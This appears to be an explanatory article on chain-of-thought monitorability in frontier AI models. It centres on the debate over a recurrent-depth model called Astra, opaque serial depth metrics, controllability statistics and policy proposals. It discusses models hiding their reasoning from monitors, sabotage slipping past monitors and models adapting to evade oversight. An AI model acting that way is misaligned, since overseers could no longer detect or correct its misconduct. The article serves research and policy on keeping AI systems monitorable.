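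The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It calls monitorability a new and fragile opportunity and describes several ways of losing it. Training that rewards only correct results might let a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Training that reasoning to look good might make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. New architectures might carry the reasoning in a model's internal numbers, which researchers call latent reasoning or "neuralese". The paper cites two examples of such architectures, including a 2025 design with recurrent depth, which reuses the same layers several times for each token.

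Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to go ahead with a new architecture, but they did not ask for a ban. They also warned that a firm promise to protect chains of thought in their present form could rule out better safety methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author.

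### Counting the hidden steps

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. Counting one step per layer gives a rough idea of how much a model's design can change this depth.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Intermediate results it must write in the squaring example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once for each word | 100 | 4 |
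| The same 100 layers, run twice for each word | 200 | 2 |
| Hidden state carried from the last layer back to the first across 1,000 words | 100,000 | 0 |

The second row, recurrent depth, removes some of what a monitor could read but leaves the model dependent on written text. The third row is full latent reasoning, which would let a model finish the calculation without writing anything. The two differ by a factor of 500, and much of the dispute in September was about which of them Astra resembled.

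Layers are a crude unit because engineers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a stricter measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another, assuming the rest run at the same time. By this measure, adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps, because the computer can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

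By this measure, Google's smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662. The largest has 27 times as many learned numbers but only 2.6 times the depth. Companies can therefore make ordinary transformers much bigger without giving them much more room for hidden serial reasoning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what counts as readable. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, proposed an answer in September, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set it out formally in November. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, if developers have not added new symbols for the model's own use, and if they have not retrained the model to treat words as a code for something else. For a standard transformer,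 Redwood Research gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

Here d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and n is the number of tokens in the text. With 100 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of about a million tokens, the depth is 100 × (48 + 20 + 17), or 8,500. Doubling the length of the text adds 100 to the depth, while running the layers twice adds 8,500.

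No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown little in recent years because developers have let models write for longer instead. Redwood would be surprised if any company's secret model had more than twice that depth. Hybrid architectures, which mix attention with memory layers that need less computation, can raise depth somewhat. Kimi K3, a Chinese hybrid model, has significantly more depth per layer than a standard transformer, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but Redwood attributes this to its own definition of depth, which counts long chains of trivial calculations as if they were serious ones.

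The great advantage of the measure is that anyone with the design and the training plan can work out the depth before training starts, when the design is still easy to change. But because depth is calculated in advance, it doesn't reflect what happens to the text later. A model whose chain of thought had decayed into gibberish during training would have the same depth as before. Depth also gives an overseer no information about harmful acts that need only a few steps, because any model can plan those without writing.

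### September 2026

On Tuesday 1 September, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and would also make the model show less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that it is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

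Greenblatt wrote that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Much of the alarm was about other companies copying the technique. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) reports that several experts said these companies would extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all.

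Pachocki replied about four hours after the story broke. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He added that monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on the architecture.

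His figure rules out full latent reasoning, which would have raised depth by a factor of hundreds or more. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, and he called the clarification "great news". But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design when it released that model, so outsiders can't calculate the limit that the figure implies for Astra. The figure also doesn't show how much depth increased from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, Sol could have had 50 and Astra 200. Both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

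When OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed lower monitorability than Sol among the most important facts about the launch. The system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, calls the decrease "substantial". For a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions, it reports "significantly lower" monitorability than Sol's at most lengths of output, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, who was by then working at OpenAI, said that monitors of this kind still worked reliably in practice. Both statements can be true, but Korbak's is less reassuring if monitorability keeps falling.

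The clearest figures are for what OpenAI calls controllability, which is how reliably a model can follow instructions about the form of its own written reasoning. A model that cannot do this would also struggle to disguise its reasoning. In March, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

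OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because its tests showed Astra behaving better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long critique of the system card, objects that some of this evidence comes from reading the chain of thought. If a monitor caught 90% of one model's misconduct and 45% of another's, the second model would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. Detection probably fell by much less than that, since many damaging acts are visible in what a model does, but poorer detection could still explain some of the improvement.

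### A deeper model or a more capable one?

Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to any direct training on the chain of thought. His evidence was that controllability had risen steadily during Astra's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that across several generations it had correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Pachocki gave a similar explanation but listed more causes. He said that models now work in settings where reasoning blends with messages to people and other AI systems, that they manage their own reasoning better, and that better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

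Others suspected the architecture. Redwood Research considered the cause unclear but thought the public evidence was consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Some people took a middle position, such as the researcher known as xuan, who agreed that recurrent depth lets a model do more in each pass but compared the effect to adding some layers.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to be explained by a simple trend in capability. It also notes that OpenAI's own March study found that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, the opposite of what happened with Astra. It lists other possible causes, including accidental pressure on the chain of thought during training and training data that now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading models' chains of thought.

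The controllability figures fit a trend better than a sudden jump. Percentages cannot exceed 100, so log-odds, which Scientist AI's guardrail uses, are a fairer way to compare the steps.

| Model | Success at controlling its written reasoning | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | −4.1 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | −1.7 | +2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 0.4 | +2.1 |

On this scale, Astra's rise over Sol is slightly smaller than Sol's rise over its predecessor. OpenAI has not said whether Sol had recurrent depth. If it did not, the new architecture is not needed to explain Astra's rise. Three models are very few to infer a trend from.

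Astra departs most from the trend when it works without written reasoning, which is where extra depth should show up. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before release and found it by far the best GPT model at problems it had to answer with no written working. This ability is usually measured as a time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes expected from Astra's general ability. The institute cautioned that some test questions might have been in the training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis, gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes and a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour.

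OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, co-written by Pachocki and published on 10 November 2026, found that better text prediction and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written text, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase controllability. The paper does not estimate how much each contributed to Astra. But architecture and general capability are both among the factors it identifies, so the September argument about which was to blame probably had no single answer.

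The causes of declining monitorability matter for policy. A company can remove recurrent depth from its next model, but this will only slow the decline if ordinary progress in pretraining also erodes monitorability. OpenAI expects pretraining to have this effect, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

### A standard for results

Recurrent depth is not yet hard to give up, because it runs on the same chips as other transformers and a company could drop it from the next model it trains. But it could become entrenched as customers get used to the lower price and engineers tune their methods to it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that if companies go much further, groups of AI agents might start to communicate in internal numbers because it is more efficient, and that returning to models that reason in words would then be hugely expensive.

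Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic and another author of the 2025 paper, proposed that a company use a model internally only if the model cannot complete sophisticated sabotage in tests without a monitor catching it, even after a serious effort to bring out its abilities. The monitor may use any method the company uses in practice, including tools that interpret the model's internal numbers. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement by the companies or some transparency requirement instead of a full ban.

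This rule is appealing because people who disagree about architecture can accept it. Someone who thinks latent reasoning is safe, because tools for reading a model's internal numbers will improve, can prove it by passing the test. A company that fails can build a better monitor or undo the change that made monitoring harder. The rule also covers every cause on OpenAI's list, since the test applies whether a model became hard to monitor through recurrent depth or through more training.

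Critics of the proposal, who favour a rule about architectures, have two main objections. The first is that a test for sabotage covers only the kinds of misconduct its designers thought of, while a readable chain of thought sometimes reveals problems that nobody was looking for. Even for the kinds the test covers, a monitor that catches all of 200 attempts could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

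The other objection is that the test can only be run after the company has paid for the model and its staff have worked on it for months, when a release date may be near. Whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities is a matter of judgement, and everyone making that judgement has a reason to be lenient. The company is like the owner of an old coal plant, whose construction cost is already spent. Retraining the model from scratch would be so expensive that the company would probably choose a partial repair.

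Evidence may also build up too slowly to help. Suppose the time horizon without written reasoning starts at 10 minutes for both an ordinary transformer and a new design, then doubles with each generation of the transformer and triples with each generation of the new design.

| Generations later | Ordinary design | New design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 |
| 2 | 40 minutes | 90 minutes | 2.3 |
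| 3 | 80 minutes | 270 minutes | 3.4 |

The plausible range for Astra, from 8 minutes to an hour, is wider than any of these ratios. With measurements that rough, researchers might need three or more generations to be confident that the new design was the cause, and by then the company's software, prices and research plans could depend on it. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and the critics conclude that the matter is best settled before companies invest heavily in such designs.

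Hubinger's side answers that it is much easier to get a technique pulled from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring than to stop it on suspicion. Companies that see a competitor gaining from a design will want more than an argument. The critics accept that evidence would help but doubt that it will always exist in time.

OpenAI's November study somewhat weakens the timing objection, because it suggests that researchers can measure how a change in architecture affects unwritten reasoning. If companies ran such comparisons on small models before each large training run, they could get evidence early. Small models may not behave like large ones, though, and the staff running the comparison would work for the company that wanted the new design. Several participants thought that a rule about results and a rule about architecture would work best together, since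 an early limit on designs would reduce some of the pressure on the later test.

### A limit on designs

The industry already had a mild norm against latent reasoning when Astra appeared. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI companies, including OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January, recommends that "all else equal" developers prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, until tools for reading a model's internal numbers give similar insight. The condition "all else equal" weakens the norm considerably, because companies adopt a new architecture when it performs better or costs less. Adler's red line was therefore closer to a shared expectation than to a rule.

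After the Astra report, several people, including some inside OpenAI, asked for something firmer. Jasmine Wang called for several companies to commit to avoiding neuralese. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model "would be one of the darkest in the current AI era", and that he would love the companies to commit to never training one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought companies should agree on shared bounds for monitorability, which is closer to Hubinger's approach.

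A ban needs a definition, and one based on opaque serial depth works well for extreme cases. Any limit between about 35,000 and a few million would allow every known model that reasons in text and exclude one that carried hidden state across thousands of words. Recurrent depth is harder to define a limit for because it falls below that range. Replacing 120 layers with 60 layers run twice barely changes the depth, while running the 120 layers twice doubles it, which Redwood considers equivalent to years of growth under the old approach. Companies that wanted to stop at Astra would have to choose a limit near the present maximum and defend it against each small increase.

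The 2025 paper's caution also applies. A ban chosen now would remain in force even if researchers learned to read internal numbers well, unless the companies agreed on a way to revise it, as members of the Montreal Protocol can for chemicals already on their list. A limit on depth also does nothing about causes of declining monitorability other than architecture, which is a serious gap if OpenAI is right about Astra.

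### Reports and the cost of staying readable

For several days in September, outsiders tried to work out the facts about Astra from an anonymous source and a few social media posts. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, compared this to arguing about a public company's finances without audited accounts. He wanted laws that would let independent experts examine AI companies' architectural choices and report their findings to the government and the public.

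Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the release, describes how companies could start without waiting for a law. A company would regularly publish the opaque serial depth of all its models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Internal prototypes would count, because stopping a design early in research is much easier than stopping it later. Outside experts would verify the figures and review the company's evidence on monitorability about every six months. The company would also publish a policy covering which architectures worry it, what evidence would convince it that they are safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

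The experts would not need to see the secret design. Redwood thinks interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements, could be enough. A company could also give its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same published method. If Pachocki's reply had followed this scheme, it would have named a model whose depth anyone can calculate. The scheme shares a weakness with the treaty on CFCs, which relies on countries to report their own production. But measurements of the atmosphere provided an independent check on CFCs, and nothing comparable exists for a secret model.

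Reporting does not stop anyone from building an opaque model. Whether companies will hold back depends on what they would lose by doing so, which Delaney, Guest and Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, call the "monitorability tax". Their paper, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, considers voluntary industry agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. The larger the tax compared with the benefit to society, the stronger the measure needed.

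Suppose latent reasoning would save each of five companies $1 billion a year, but each company that adopted it would raise expected accident costs by $0.5 billion a year for each of the five. A company that switched alone would gain $0.5 billion. If all five switched, each would save $1 billion but bear $2.5 billion in expected accident costs, leaving it $1.5 billion worse off. They would all benefit from an agreement not to switch, although each would be tempted to break it. If the saving were $5 billion instead, each would gain $2.5 billion when all five switched, so the companies would have no reason to make an agreement, even if people outside the industry bore much larger losses. Only governments could then preserve readable reasoning, and a government that acted alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage.

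Nobody has published a good estimate of the tax. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that make sense whatever its size. Developers would publish monitorability tests, governments would build the means to verify compliance before they need them, and outside researchers would look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve the current one fail.

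The European Union has gone furthest towards making such reports official. The 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they can do to show that they comply with the AI Act, file this information with the EU's AI Office. This gives a regulator information that the American public gets only if a company chooses to release it. The filing does not by itself set a minimum level of monitorability.

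| Proposal | What it restricts | When it takes effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome standard (Hubinger) | Use of models that can get sabotage past a monitor | After training | Companies judge models they have already paid for |
| Limit on architectures | Designs above a set depth | Before training | Misses declines that have other causes |
| Reporting scheme (Redwood Research) | Nothing directly | Every six months or so | Works only if somebody acts on the reports |
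| EU code of practice | Nothing directly | When a developer reports on a model | Outsiders may not see the filing |

### The position in early December

The nearest thing to a commitment is OpenAI's statement in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well aligned. The card does not define the limit. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, conceded that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was diminishing. He called for mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

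OpenAI also promised more details of Astra's architecture, but on 5 December *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, meaning one with recurrent depth. The calls for a joint commitment had not led to a public agreement among the leading companies. No government was known to have limited an architecture on these grounds. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured Astra's unwritten reasoning but could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor the model when it worked as an agent.

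Research had moved faster than policy. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) showed that developers can train a model to include more of the information a monitor needs in its written reasoning, whether or not the model's monitorability had declined. The gains may not survive further training or a model that adapts to evade the monitor, and the researchers have not yet tested this properly. The approach is also in some tension with the Frontier Model Forum's advice not to train chains of thought to look nice, though its aim is to make them more informative, not to improve their appearance.

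The post by draganover raises a problem that limiting recurrent depth would not solve. It collects evidence that the better a base model predicts text, the more the finished model can do without writing its reasoning down. Companies have pursued better prediction since the first language models, and it is the main purpose of pretraining. OpenAI has published how prediction and unwritten reasoning are related in its own models, and draganover wants every leading company to do the same. With those figures, outsiders could estimate how much of the next decline in readable reasoning came from ordinary progress and how much from a change in design.
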